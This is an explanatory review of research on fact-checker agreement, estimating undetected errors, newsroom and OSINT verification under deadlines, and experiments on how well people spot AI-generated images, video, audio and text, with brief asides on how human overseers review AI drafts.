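The two studies have similar percentages but different conclusions. Lim found good agreement on obvious truths and falsehoods and much less on statements in between. Lee and colleagues concluded that the two organisations they compared agreed almost completely, with one real contradiction in 749 matches.

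Snopes and PolitiFact gave differing verdicts in 228 pairs of fact-checks, but reading each pair to see why the ratings differed left only one conflict. In 98 cases Snopes had used a category that PolitiFact lacks, such as "Miscaptioned" or "Scam". In 59 the two had emphasised different parts of a claim. For example, both found that members of Congress had not received a 21% pay rise, but PolitiFact softened its rating to "Mostly False" because their office budgets had gone up. Another 57 pairs were about different claims, and in 13 Snopes had called a claim unproven that PolitiFact rated false. The remaining case concerned whether the politician Ben Carson had said that illegal immigrants caught voting should lose their citizenship. He had written "anyone", and the two organisations disagreed about whom he meant.

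The studies differ mainly in what they count as disagreement. The 70% is the better figure for whether a reader would see the same label in both places, while a figure closer to that of Lee and colleagues is better for whether the fact-checkers disagreed about what happened. Ratings mix these two kinds of disagreement. Poynter (2017), discussing an early version of Lim's work, called assigning a rating an editorial method, not a scientific one.

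The figure of one in 749 probably understates disagreement, because the researchers read only the pairs with different verdicts. In a test on Lim's data, about a quarter of the pairs their software matched were not the same claim, so some of the 521 agreements are probably mismatches too. Two unrelated claims can easily both be false, since fact-checkers mostly pick claims they suspect. Snopes rated about 29% of its claims true or mostly true, and PolitiFact about 11%. If both had assigned ratings at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on whether a claim was at least mostly true about 67% of the time.

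*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared PolitiFact and the *Post* again, using statements Donald Trump made during his first term. Of 513 statements that PolitiFact rated half true or worse, 77% were also in the *Post*'s database of false and misleading statements. Across about 109 statements, their ratings of how bad a statement was had a correlation of 0.45 (1 would be a perfect match). The researchers report near-complete agreement on whether a statement was false at all. But the database contained no statements the *Post* had judged true, so the *Post* could hardly disagree with PolitiFact about a falsehood except by leaving it out.

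The researchers partly made up for this by searching the *Post*'s database for the 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated true or mostly true, and they found one. They also checked ten statements themselves without consulting any fact-checker. All four researchers agreed on eight. For the other two, one researcher thought the evidence was too ambiguous for a firm verdict. This is a better test of accuracy than comparing ratings, but ten statements is a very small sample.

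All these studies cover claims that more than one organisation chose to check, and such claims are unusual. Altuncu and colleagues collected 113,762 distinct claims from 39 organisations, and software found such overlaps for 2,977 of them, or under 3%. Widely shared political claims may be easier to check than an obscure video with no known author, and agreement on those claims is weak evidence of how fact-checkers would judge the video.

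### Why agreement is not accuracy

Two fact-checkers can agree because both are right, or because both relied on the same mistaken source. Suppose, hypothetically, that each misjudges 10% of true-or-false claims and their errors are unrelated. They will agree 82% of the time, and about 1% of their shared verdicts will be wrong. If they instead take each answer from the same news report, and 10% of such reports are wrong, they will always agree, which would look better in an agreement study, but 10% of their shared verdicts will be wrong.

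Fact-checkers share sources. The GDELT Project's *Fact-Checkers Rely Heavily on Media Reports for 'Truth'* notes that they often base verdicts on news coverage. Under the IFCN code, fact-checkers should use primary sources where suitable ones exist, and generally more than one named source, but two news articles may both come from one agency report. Fact-checkers also read each other's work. Snopes rated a claim about the rapper DMX and a COVID-19 vaccine as unproven. Three days later, PolitiFact rated the claim false and cited Snopes's article.

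### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake, can in principle also estimate how many errors there are. Biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Take an invented fact-checking site. Over a year, its readers find 20 errors and rival outlets find 15, with 5 errors on both lists. Together they have found 20 + 15 − 5 = 30 different errors. The rivals found 5 of the readers' 20, or a quarter. If they are equally good at finding the errors that readers missed, their 15 must be a quarter of the total, which makes 60:

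$$\text{estimated total} = \frac{20 \times 15}{5} = 60$$

So about 30 errors remain unfound. The overlap is so small that one more shared error would lower the estimated total to 50, and one fewer would raise it to 75.

The calculation assumes that an error on one list is no more or less likely than any other error to be on the second list. This is rarely true, because some errors are much easier to spot than others. Suppose the site really has 60 errors, 15 of them glaring and 45 subtle. Readers find 12 glaring errors and 8 subtle ones, and rivals find 12 glaring and 3 subtle. Even if the two groups never communicate, their lists will share about 10 errors, nearly all of them glaring. The formula then gives 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Since the lists contain 25 different errors, the editor would think 5 were left, when there are really 35.

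Rivals who copy from readers' complaints also inflate the overlap, which makes the estimate too low. If they deliberately skip errors that readers have already reported, the overlap shrinks and the estimate comes out too high. Errors that neither group could ever spot don't affect the estimate, however many there are.

### An overseer's log of caught mistakes

Suppose an overseer reviews 5,000 drafts from an AI system in a month and logs 40 mistakes. The system may be very accurate, or the overseer may be missing most of its errors. As at NPR, the log could grow because someone started looking harder. A manager who rewards short logs may therefore get less checking instead of better drafts.

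Comparing the log with customers' complaints won't give a capture-recapture estimate. The overseer corrects the mistakes she catches before customers see them, so the two lists will hardly overlap even if both are thorough. A second reviewer would need to read the same uncorrected drafts without seeing the log. If that reviewer found 30 mistakes, 20 of them already logged, the estimate would be 60 in total, with 10 still unfound. But both reviewers may notice a wrong date and miss a well-argued wrong conclusion. Persuasive output is therefore likely to make the estimate too low, and the missing errors would be the ones that most need catching.

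Rechecking a random sample of approved drafts avoids the need for two overlapping lists. If 6 of 300 turn out to be wrong, about 2% of approved drafts probably are. This works only if the rechecker can recognise an error, and specialists often disagree about what counts as one. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), experts with fact-checking experience judged about 300 claims from AI-written answers on politics and current events. Their agreement was 0.39, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They disagreed mostly about how strictly to read a claim, such as whether the evidence supported saying that "most states" held a certain view of the UN Security Council.

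Wilde and colleagues also had a senior fact-checker review over 200 claims that the experts had passed but an AI judge had flagged as false. In 60% of them, the flag was correct or pointed to a meaningful ambiguity, such as a statement that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained. An overseer's error log based on the experts' verdicts would have missed all of these. The other 40% were false alarms, which a log based on the AI judge would have wrongly counted as errors. The experts had been told to mark ambiguous claims true, so some of the 60% were not oversights under their instructions. Changing that instruction would lengthen the log even with the same AI system and reviewers.

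## What interviews and observation show about verification under time pressure

Corrections and error logs rarely record how a verifier reached a decision, so researchers have interviewed verifiers and, less often, watched them work in their offices. The interviews give a fairly consistent account of what verifiers try to do, but a less complete account of how time pressure affects those habits.

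### The people interviewed

For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checking professionals about their methods and what they need from automated tools. The call for volunteers drew more than 200 spurious responses and only 31 genuine ones. The ten worked on five continents, but three were Polish and all the interviews were in English. No new themes appeared after the eighth interview, so the researchers had probably heard the main concerns, though they could not tell how common each one was.

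Solopova (2025), in *From Trust to Truth*, interviewed fact-checkers, AI developers and officials in Germany and Ukraine. She asked how accurate a tool would have to be before they tried it. The German fact-checkers' answers averaged about 93%, and the Ukrainian fact-checkers' answers averaged 70%. Only 13 people answered, across all professions and both countries, and Solopova says the sample is too small to support conclusions about such differences.

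Cazzamatta and Sarısakaloğlu (2025), in *AI-Generated Misinformation*, combined 13 expert interviews with 136 verification articles from Brazil, Germany and the United Kingdom, published in 2023 and 2024. They found that fact-checkers had verified only a limited amount of AI-generated misinformation, and that detection methods varied by country. The articles are a useful check on the interviews because they record what fact-checkers published. But *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) notes that fact-checkers choose the claims they think worth checking and do not publish the result of every investigation. The articles therefore omit cases that fact-checkers abandoned, perhaps because they ran out of time.

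### Small teams and short deadlines

For its *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), the International Fact-Checking Network surveyed 141 organisations, about 78% of its members, in February 2026. About 62% had ten or fewer full-time employees, and more than a third had five or fewer. During 2025, 38% cut staff while 23% added some, and 45% lost revenue. Three-quarters described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis. The survey probably understates these problems because closed organisations could not answer it. Ryan (2026) counted more than 30 fact-checking projects that stopped posting in 2025 and only ten that started, in *2026 census*.

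An organisation with fewer staff can publish less instead of spending less time on each check. Every topic in the survey had fewer organisations covering it than a year earlier, which fits that explanation, although the network says the reason is unclear.

Some safeguards are hard for small teams to staff. The German organisation CORRECTIV told Solopova that it traditionally follows a "six-eye principle", under which three people review a finding. In an organisation with five employees, that is most of the staff. CORRECTIV also wondered whether an AI tool could count as the third reviewer or only as a fourth. As a fourth, it may catch more errors but would not reduce the work of the other three.

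David Michael Lamb, whose visual verification team at CBC has a core of six to eight people, says a single check can take anywhere from a few minutes to several hours. The team also trains colleagues to verify material. CBC still had to issue corrections after broadcasting AI-generated aerial footage of Hurricane Melissa in October 2025, the Review of Journalism reports. General reporters may have far less time. In Retraction Watch's *Why don’t journalists circle back to cover retractions?* (2026), Malgorzata Iwaniec-Thompson, who has studied how the press covers retracted research, says some have as little as 15 minutes for verification. Nobody pays them to check whether a journal has since retracted a study.

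### Which checks go first

Ivor Shapiro, Colette Brin and their research assistants asked 28 Canadian newspaper journalists how they had checked the details in one of their articles. Hong (2013) reports that all 28 said they always checked the spelling of names. They also took care over quotations and locations. They usually did not cross-check background information, reconstructed dialogue or what people said about their own past, unless the material was extremely controversial or potentially libellous.

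The journalists regarded a misspelled name as "a very visible error" that could damage their credibility. Asking someone to spell their name takes seconds, while confirming an account of their childhood could take days. Nobody timed these journalists as a deadline approached, so we can only infer which checks they drop first. They probably start with slow checks on details that readers are unlikely to question.

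*The When, Why, How and So-What of Verifications* (Barnoy and Reich, 2019) compared items that reporters had verified with items they had not. Reporters relied on their sources by default and checked when they had reason for doubt. They decided whether to verify mostly by weighing risk and opportunity. How often they verified was surprisingly stable, but the checks ranged from confirming a technical detail to a full investigation. A newsroom under pressure could therefore do as many checks as before, but shallower ones.

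An important story can prompt more checking, but it can also be a reason to publish early. An American investigative journalist told Warren and colleagues that she had redone one fact-check about seven times, because each new draft needed checking again. First Draft's *1 in 4 UK journalists believe it is 'justified'* reports on a 2016 survey in which, when asked about "an important story", a quarter of British journalists thought publishing unverified content could be justified. Those surveyed described pressure to keep up with competitors. A reporter with exclusive documents can take the time to check repeatedly, but may feel unable to wait for a second check on a video that every rival also has.

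Overseers with a quota of AI drafts could make the same choices, correcting slips that a client would notice and skipping the slower checks. The interviews with journalists make this plausible but do not test it.

### When verifiers turn to software

Fact-checkers are most comfortable with AI early in the process. Cuartielles (2026) interviewed representatives of 20 organisations in southern Europe and found that they used it mainly for gathering, monitoring and detection. Warren and colleagues' interviewees were happy for software to search social media for claims worth checking, because a poor suggestion did little harm, but they were much more sceptical about letting it decide whether a claim was true. *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) reports similar boundaries from interviews with 29 fact-checkers, even though some of their organisations had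 built chatbots that check claims for the public.

Suspected synthetic media are an exception, because verifiers increasingly doubt what they can see for themselves. An Indian fact-checker told Warren and colleagues that he might be 50% sure an item was AI-generated, then become more confident after seeing a detector's confidence score.

A fact-checker can reasonably revise his estimate when a detector flags a picture as AI-generated. Suppose, using invented figures, that the detector flags 80% of AI-generated pictures and 10% of authentic ones. If he initially thinks the picture is 50% likely to be fake, a flag should raise his estimate to about 89%. If he starts at 10%, the flag should raise it to about 47%. Both results assume that the detector's mistakes are unrelated to his own. If he and the detector are both reacting to waxy-looking skin, the flag is weaker evidence than the calculation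 implies.

Five of the ten interviewees compared verdicts from several tools. Others had trouble with the tools' scores. One Polish interviewee asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another said a percentage alone would make him more sceptical, but he would welcome a reason, for example that a key report came from a scientist with a record of retracted papers.

A detector score can also come late in an argument, after other evidence. *The First AI War*, by Factnameh, an Iranian fact-checking organisation based in Canada, describes a picture that supposedly showed an Israeli F-35 shot down in June 2025. The picture had a misplaced Star of David, the wrong scale and untouched grass around the wreck. Factnameh also ran a detector, which gave 98% certainty that the picture was AI-generated. Because the flaws were so obvious, the score may have done more to persuade readers than to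 establish whether the picture was real.

DW wants its journalists to be able to verify an item independently before they consult an AI tool, so that the tool's answer does not bias them. This should reduce automation bias, but the tool then saves less time. In the experience of VoxUkraine, a Ukrainian organisation, chatbots tend to favour sources that support the user's hypothesis. A hurried verifier who asks a chatbot to confirm a hunch may therefore get references chosen to fit it.

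VoxUkraine's staff also found that detectors missed fakes more often than they wrongly flagged authentic material. Solopova's respondents said the tools handled easy cases well but struggled with the ones where people needed help. If that is right, a detector would be least useful to a verifier who saves it for the hardest items. These are impressions of tools from around 2024, and measuring the tools' error rates would require tests.

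### How open-source investigators build a case

The Berkeley Protocol is the most formal guide to open-source investigation, also called open-source intelligence (OSINT), and sets standards for investigators whose findings may end up in court. The UN Human Rights Office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, released it in 2020. Bellingcat, an investigative group founded in 2014, publishes practical guides to many of the same techniques.

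A post can disappear within minutes, so investigators save it before they analyse it. They keep the web address, a capture of the whole page, the image or video file and a note of who collected it and when. They also compute the file's hash, a short string of characters derived from its contents. Changing even one pixel would almost certainly produce a different hash, so investigators can use it to show that the file has not changed since collection. They cannot use it to show what happened to the file before then. They then work on a copy and leave the original untouched.

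Investigators geolocate a picture by listing fixed features, such as a church tower, a bend in the road and the spacing of windows, and looking for them in satellite or street-level images. One matching feature is weak evidence, because many towns have a church tower. Several features in the right arrangement are much stronger evidence, provided the investigator also looks for anything that doesn't fit. A successful match identifies only the place, and someone could still have used AI to add an explosion to a real photograph of that street.

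**Dating.** The time of the earliest known upload gives the latest possible date for a picture. Buildings that appear or disappear in satellite images can narrow the range, and so can the weather. Bellingcat's guides also explain how to use shadows:

$$\tan(\text{sun's elevation}) = \frac{\text{height of object}}{\text{length of its shadow}}$$

If a lamp post three metres high casts a four-metre shadow, the sun is about 37 degrees above the horizon. If the investigator knows the place and the date, the sun will usually be at that height once in the morning and once in the afternoon, and the direction of the shadow shows which. If the investigator knows only the place, the shadow leaves two possible times of year, such as late April and late August, when the sun follows nearly the same path, and it cannot identify the year.

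Ten accounts posting the same clip count as one source. Independent corroboration would be something like a second video, shot from another window by someone with no connection to whoever filmed the first. The Verification Handbook's *Verification Fundamentals* gives journalists two questions for any source: "How do they know that? How else do they know that?" The Oregon outlet could have asked both about the clip from the candidate's supporter.

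Like newsroom verifiers, investigators grade their confidence in each finding separately, so that a strong match on location doesn't make the date look more certain than it is. They also note what would change their minds. The Berkeley Protocol also encourages them to consider competing explanations, which helps guard against confirmation bias.

A newsroom with 15 minutes can't do all of this. Preserving the material first still makes sense, because it takes a minute or two and may be impossible an hour later. The rest can continue after the newsroom publishes a cautious report or decides to wait.

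AI systems now help with open-source intelligence (OSINT) too, but the review *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) found that verification was the stage researchers had studied least. Only one of the papers it covered directly measured how often an OSINT system made things up.

### Leaving the page

For a study first published in 2017, Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, education researchers at Stanford University, watched ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge unfamiliar websites while thinking aloud. This meant they did not have to rely on verifiers' descriptions of their methods.

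One task used articles about bullying from two medical organisations. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the main professional body for children's doctors. The American College of Pediatricians is a small group that broke away after the Academy supported adoption by same-sex couples. Both sites looked professional. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable, compared with half of the historians and a fifth of the students.

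The historians and students tended to stay on the site, where they read the article closely and considered its references, layout and logo. The fact-checkers glanced at it, then opened new browser tabs and searched for what other people said about the organisation. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading. In this task, it was both more accurate and much faster. A deadline doesn't necessarily make a verifier less accurate if it reduces the time spent closely studying a page that its owner designed to look trustworthy.

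Even experts in the subject may fail to detect fakes through close study. The OSINT review describes a small experiment in which ten professional threat hunters, who look for intruders in computer networks, were as likely to accept AI-written fake threat reports as authentic ones.

Wineburg and McGrew did not train anyone, and people who are already good at evaluating online sources may be more likely to become fact-checkers. Better evidence that training works comes from a 2022 field study by Wineburg and other colleagues. High school students who took six lessons on evaluating online sources, including lateral reading, improved more than students in comparable classes without the lessons. The tasks resembled what the students had practised, and none involved new footage, such as a video of an explosion, that no other site had written about yet.

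### Whether an overseer has anywhere else to look

A fact-checker can look up the reputation of a website's owner, but a new AI answer has no reputation of its own, and the general record of the system that wrote it is little help in judging whether that particular answer is right. An overseer can still look outside the answer and check what it refers to.

*Epstein Files Engine* (2026) describes a tool that *The New York Times* built for this kind of work. After a large release of documents about Jeffrey Epstein in early 2026, reporters could ask an AI agent questions and receive a report with citations to the files. The newspaper told them not to trust the agent's statistical claims, to treat its reports as fallible, and to check findings against the cited documents and add their own reporting. By mid-June, more than 100 journalists had asked 4,500 questions, and at least 20 of the resulting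 reports had contributed to published articles. These figures do not measure how often anyone opened the cited documents or found a mistake.

One interviewee told Warren and colleagues that she would click through to each source an AI gave her and make sure that it supported the claim. This would expose an invented or misread document, but not one that the AI left out. Suppose an answer cites ten files accurately and omits an eleventh that contradicts them. Every source would support its claim, but the conclusion would still be wrong. To find the eleventh file, the overseer has to search the archive herself, ideally with terms that the AI did not suggest.

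Asking a second AI system does not necessarily help. TPS's *Fact-Checkers Battle AI-Generated Hoaxes with Fewer Tools, Greater Stakes* describes how the chatbot Grok misidentified a recent photograph from Gaza as one of a Yazidi girl in Syria in 2014. Anyone who relied on Grok would have rejected an authentic picture. A reverse image search can also mislead, but it returns pages that a person can open and date.

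Some AI outputs give the overseer much less to look up. If an AI system recommends one of two drugs for development, the overseer can check the trial results it cites, but evidence on whether it chose well may not exist for years. Lateral reading therefore carries over best to AI claims about existing records. It helps less with a forecast, or with a long argument whose facts are correct but whose conclusion does not follow from them. In those cases the overseer is closer to the historians in Wineburg and McGrew's study, with little to go on except the text.

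### How far to trust these accounts

Interviews are good evidence that a rule or practice exists and of the reasons people give for it, but weaker evidence that people follow it. *Amateur Footage*, an older Tow Center study of how newsrooms handled pictures from the public, drew on 64 interviews. Managers and senior editors were quick to stress the importance of verification, but there was little awareness of the specific techniques it required.

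Verifiers may also not know how they decide. Several of Warren and colleagues' interviewees struggled to explain their reasoning and mentioned instinct or gut feeling. Fact-checkers also explain their work for a living, so in an interview they could easily make a decision sound more orderly than it was without meaning to mislead anyone. A Polish editor said that research "can be chaotic" but that the published article must proceed step by step.

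Reich and Barnoy, in *How News Become “News” in Increasingly Complex Ecosystems*, describe reconstruction interviews, in which journalists go through recently published pieces and recount step by step how they produced each one. Asking about particular pieces helps because it makes it harder for journalists to recite general principles, but a journalist who never noticed a flaw can't report having missed it.

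Observers can see things that nobody mentions, although their presence may change how people behave. *From Fact Checking to Content Moderation Inside a Newsroom* (2026) studied 35 fact-checkers and editors at one European institution over two years. The staff wanted to tell their story but stay loyal to their employer. Software can record behaviour in more detail. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) used session logs and recordings to study 22 people checking an article with AI and manual tools. The participants came from university and research mailing lists, and on average rated their fact-checking experience as moderate.

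Small samples can't show how common a practice is. If a quarter of all fact-checkers routinely skipped a certain check, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 6% of the time. Volunteers are also not a random sample, and people who skip checks may be less keen to discuss their methods with a researcher.

None of these studies can isolate the effect of a deadline. Urgent stories also tend to be more important and more competitive, and they start with less evidence, so a verifier who attributes a mistake to time pressure may be wrong about the cause. To separate these influences, researchers would have to give comparable people the same material and different amounts of time, as some laboratory experiments do, or at least watch them work through a staged case, as in a role-play study of journalists using a detector.

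## Experiments on how well people recognise synthetic media

In an experiment, researchers know which items are fake, so they can count both the fakes that people accept and the real items that people wrongly reject. Newsrooms rarely discover the second kind of error. Researchers can also change one condition at a time, such as how long people look at an item. In most of these experiments, participants see or hear a series of items and say whether each is real or AI-generated, without a detector, a search engine or anyone to ask.

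### Results up to 2024

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 55.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 62% for audio, 57% for video, 53% for images and 52% for text. The margin of error around each of these figures included 50%, so the pooled results do not rule out guessing. A separate calculation from odds ratios gave 39%, which is below chance, probably because people were calling most fakes real.

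*Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) pooled 36 studies of still pictures of faces and found a similar average accuracy, 56.1%, but this time it was reliably above chance. People were more accurate on real faces than on fake ones.

Such averages combine very different results. The review *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* covered 40 studies and found that they were difficult to compare because they measured performance in so many ways. Signal detection theory puts their results on a common scale.

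### Calculating sensitivity and response bias

Researchers write sensitivity, the ability to tell fakes from real items, as d′ ("d-prime"). They calculate it from the hit rate (the share of fakes that the person calls fake) and the false-alarm rate (the share of real items that the person calls fake):

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A second measure, the criterion c, captures the person's general lean. It is positive for people who lean towards "real" and negative for people who lean towards "fake":

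$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{hit rate}) + z(\text{false-alarm rate})\right]$$

Suppose someone labels 60% of fakes and 40% of real items as fake. Since z(0.60) is about 0.25 and z(0.40) is about −0.25, d′ is about 0.5 and c is 0. Someone with a d′ of 0.5 who saw a fake and a real item side by side would pick out the fake about 64% of the time. The verifier in the earlier example, who caught 84% of fakes and wrongly rejected 16% of authentic items, has a d′ of about 2.

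A more trusting person might call only 31% of fakes and 16% of real items fake. Her d′ is also about 0.5, so she is just as good at telling the two apart, but her c is about 0.75. A study that reported only her results on fakes would show that she missed 69% of them, which sounds much worse than the first person's 40%.

### Results with newer generators

*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) recruited 973 American adults in November 2025 and showed each of them 18 silent clips of everyday scenes. Half were real, and the rest came from the video generators Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants were right 62.5% of the time, with a sensitivity (d′) of 0.66 and almost no bias towards calling clips real or AI-generated.

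Participants' confidence was surprisingly accurate on average. They expected beforehand to get 62% right, and their average certainty about each clip was 64%. But individuals often misjudged themselves. On average, they ranked themselves about 13 percentile points too high compared with other participants. Those who were too sure of their judgements were more likely to call clips human-made and more willing to share them.

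How a clip is generated strongly affects whether people recognise it as synthetic. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025), 87 people without relevant professional experience judged 36 silent clips. They recognised 79% of the clips that AI had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those it had made from a text description. They also mistook about half of the real nature footage for AI. Overall accuracy was 60%, and the study did not measure participants' confidence.

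In the study by Sarfraz and colleagues, participants labelled about 57% of the AI clips and 36% of the real clips as AI. Half of the clips were AI, and participants answered "AI" slightly less than half the time. These averages do not support the paper's conclusion that viewers were biased towards assuming that videos were synthetic.

*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) uses the material closest to breaking news. Reviewers judged nearly 18,000 videos, about 90% of them generated. They recognised 60.3% of the generated videos and 71.9% of the real ones. They could also answer "uncertain", but did so only about 6% of the time.

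#### Sound, speech and familiar people

In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, Chen and Goh (2026) tested 195 people aged 21 to 40 on short videos of public figures speaking. Each person judged four clips, and overall accuracy was 76%. Participants recognised 79% of the real videos and 72% of the deepfakes, but they were equally confident about both (about 3.6 out of 5), so they could not tell from their confidence that they were doing worse on the deepfakes.

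Being able to hear a clip seems to help people judge whether it is real. In *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), hearing participants correctly judged 88.0% of audiovisual clips, while deaf and hard-of-hearing participants correctly judged 76.4%. The gap arose mostly because the second group called more authentic clips fake, not because they missed more deepfakes. Experiments that use silent clips may therefore underestimate how well people judge ordinary footage.

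*Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro, 2026) reports 960 judgements by online workers of 96 clips from two research collections, released in 2022 and 2024. Even with sound, the workers missed 36.7% of the manipulated clips in the older collection and 54.7% in the newer one, and they wrongly flagged 22.5% of the authentic clips in each. The workers reported what kind of manipulation they suspected and where it occurred, but not how confident they were.

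Three-quarters of these clips were manipulated, so calling every clip manipulated would have scored 75%. Individual workers were right about 67% of the time on the older collection and 53% on the newer one. They scored lower partly because they leaned towards answering "authentic", but they could still tell the two kinds of clip apart to some extent.

A majority vote over the ten judgements of each clip missed 72.2% of the manipulated clips in the newer collection, considerably more than individual workers did. Voting corrects mistakes that only a few people make, but it increases errors when most people make the same mistake.

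*Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 365 participants each watched one version of an educational video and then said whether they thought it had been digitally altered. Of those who saw the version with a synthetic face and voice, 54% said it had been altered, compared with 14% of those who saw the real one. Many chose "I don't know", including 39% of those who saw the real version. The fully synthetic version scored 5.6 out of 7 for credibility, compared with 6.2 for the original. The experiment is less informative about current generators because its data and its deepfake date from 2023.

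#### Growing distrust of real speech

In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) repeated a 2021 listening game with newer speech generators. The 1,768 players recognised 71.2% of the fakes, about the same as in 2021 (72.9%), but accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong interpret this as growing scepticism rather than a decline in listeners' ability to hear the signs of synthesis.

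Listeners became somewhat more suspicious, but they also became worse at telling real speech from fake, as their sensitivity (d′) fell from about 1.2 to 0.9. If only their suspicion had increased, they would have caught more fakes, about 80% of them, but they caught slightly fewer than before. The two rounds also used different recordings, and the game presented the hardest fakes more often, so some of the change may come from the material.

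The d′ values in the table are approximate, except for the one Xue and colleagues report, because they come from the average rates.

| Study | Material | Fakes recognised | Real items recognised | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | Silent everyday clips | 62.5% overall | 62.5% overall | 0.66 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Silent clips, three AI methods | 57% | 64% | 0.5 |
| *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* | Crisis footage | 60% | 72% | 1.0 |
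| Chen and Goh | Public figures speaking | 72% | 79% | 1.4 |
| Soprano and colleagues, newer collection | Audiovisual clips | 45% | 78% | 0.6 |
| Soprano and colleagues, older collection | Audiovisual clips | 63% | 78% | 1.1 |
| Müller and Choong | Speech | 71% | 64% | 0.9 |

Results can vary widely even for one type of material. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), participants classified 54% of portraits correctly. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), people in their twenties and thirties had a d′ of about 2.3 to 2.4, which corresponds to roughly 88% accuracy for someone with no bias towards answering "real" or "AI-generated". The choice of portraits and generators probably explains much of the gap, so a single figure for how well people detect AI images means very little.

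### Does professional experience help?

None of these experiments tested professional fact-checkers. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence, from tests of 32 US government intelligence analysts before and after a short course. Before the course, the analysts were right about 72% of the images. Members of the public had scored about 75% on the larger collection these images came from.

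The analysts could zoom in and take as long as they liked. Those apparently without forensics experience scored 62.7%, against about 74% for the others, but each group had only about ten people. People with less than a year of experience did as well as those with more. Forensics experience may help a little, or forensics work may go to the more able analysts.

A general professional background gives even less reason for confidence. AI-written reports fooled the threat hunters in the OSINT review, who were experts in computer intrusions but not in how AI writes. In Müller and Choong's game, players who gave themselves the top rating for IT skill did only about four percentage points better than everyone else.

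Experience with AI writing may be far more useful. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, hired people to read 300 English non-fiction articles and judge whether a human or an AI had written each one. The majority vote of five readers who often used chatbots for writing was wrong about only one article. These readers had no special training or feedback, and they remained accurate when the AI text had been reworded to avoid detection. They noticed words that are common in AI writing, but also less obvious qualities such as formality and a lack of originality.

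This result is especially striking because Diel and colleagues found that text was the hardest medium for people in general. A majority vote does overstate the accuracy of individual readers. If their errors were independent, each would need to be right only about 93% of the time for the vote to do that well. But 93% is still much better than almost any other result in these experiments, so it is hard to argue that people cannot recognise AI output.

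The result rests on five readers and on the models of early 2025, and no direct replication seems to have appeared. Related findings are mixed:

- In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), people tried to tell human answers from those of GPT-4 or GPT-5. Frequent chatbot users had higher sensitivity in one version of the task but not in another.
- Among Kamali and colleagues' analysts, those who used generative AI daily wrongly flagged 18.5% of real images, against 40.5% for those who rarely used it. Again the groups were small.
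- Xue and colleagues found that people who used generative AI more were also more overconfident about spotting AI video.

Overseers may well become good at recognising AI text, since they read so much of it. This skill would help them much less than it would help a newspaper editor who suspects that a freelancer didn't write an article, because overseers already know that AI wrote the draft.

### Do time limits hurt?

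In *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility*, Josephs, Fosco and Oliva compared groups of about 180 people who judged similar face videos under different conditions. With no time limit, participants caught 73.3% of the deepfakes and wrongly flagged 28.1% of the real clips. When each clip disappeared after two seconds, participants caught 65.3% of the deepfakes. They were less able to tell fake from real and more inclined to answer "real".

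The effect is fairly modest, perhaps because people with no time limit answered quickly anyway. Their median response took 2.8 seconds, although the clips lasted 12 seconds.

Distraction had a similar effect. People who had to count odd digits on the screen while watching caught 67.4% of the deepfakes. They became worse at telling deepfakes from real videos, but their overall tendency to answer "real" or "fake" did not change reliably. A picture editor who is also answering messages might lose accuracy in the same way, even with plenty of time before the deadline.

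These participants were not allowed to look for evidence elsewhere, which is the work that a newsroom deadline mostly limits. A fact-checker who loses ten minutes could fail to reach the person who filmed a clip, and that might matter far more than losing ten seconds of looking at it. No experiment described here put professional fact-checkers under a deadline, so the size of that loss is unknown.

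### Do people accept fakes that suit their politics?

Most recent experiments use everyday scenes or neutral topics, so they don't test how partisanship affects belief in synthetic media. Barari, Lucas and Munger tested this directly in *Political Deepfakes Are As Credible As Other Fake Media And (Sometimes) Real Media*, first circulated in 2021, which reports two experiments with 5,750 Americans. Partisanship affected whether people believed invented scandals about politicians, but the effect was no larger for deepfakes than for the same stories in text or audio.

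When participants sorted real clips from deepfakes, their partisanship made a large difference to their accuracy on the real clips but not on the deepfakes. Confirmation bias may therefore do as much harm by leading people to reject real footage that embarrasses their side as by leading them to accept fakes.

About 80% of the judgements of deepfakes in Chen and Goh's study drew on what participants saw, heard and knew. Knowing what a politician is likely to say can expose a fake, but supporters and opponents may disagree about what is in character, so relying on this knowledge could let people's politics influence their judgements.

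These participants were members of the public. Professional fact-checkers might be less partisan because their reputations depend on impartiality, or they might be just as biased but better at justifying their judgements. None of the experiments in this section shows which is true.

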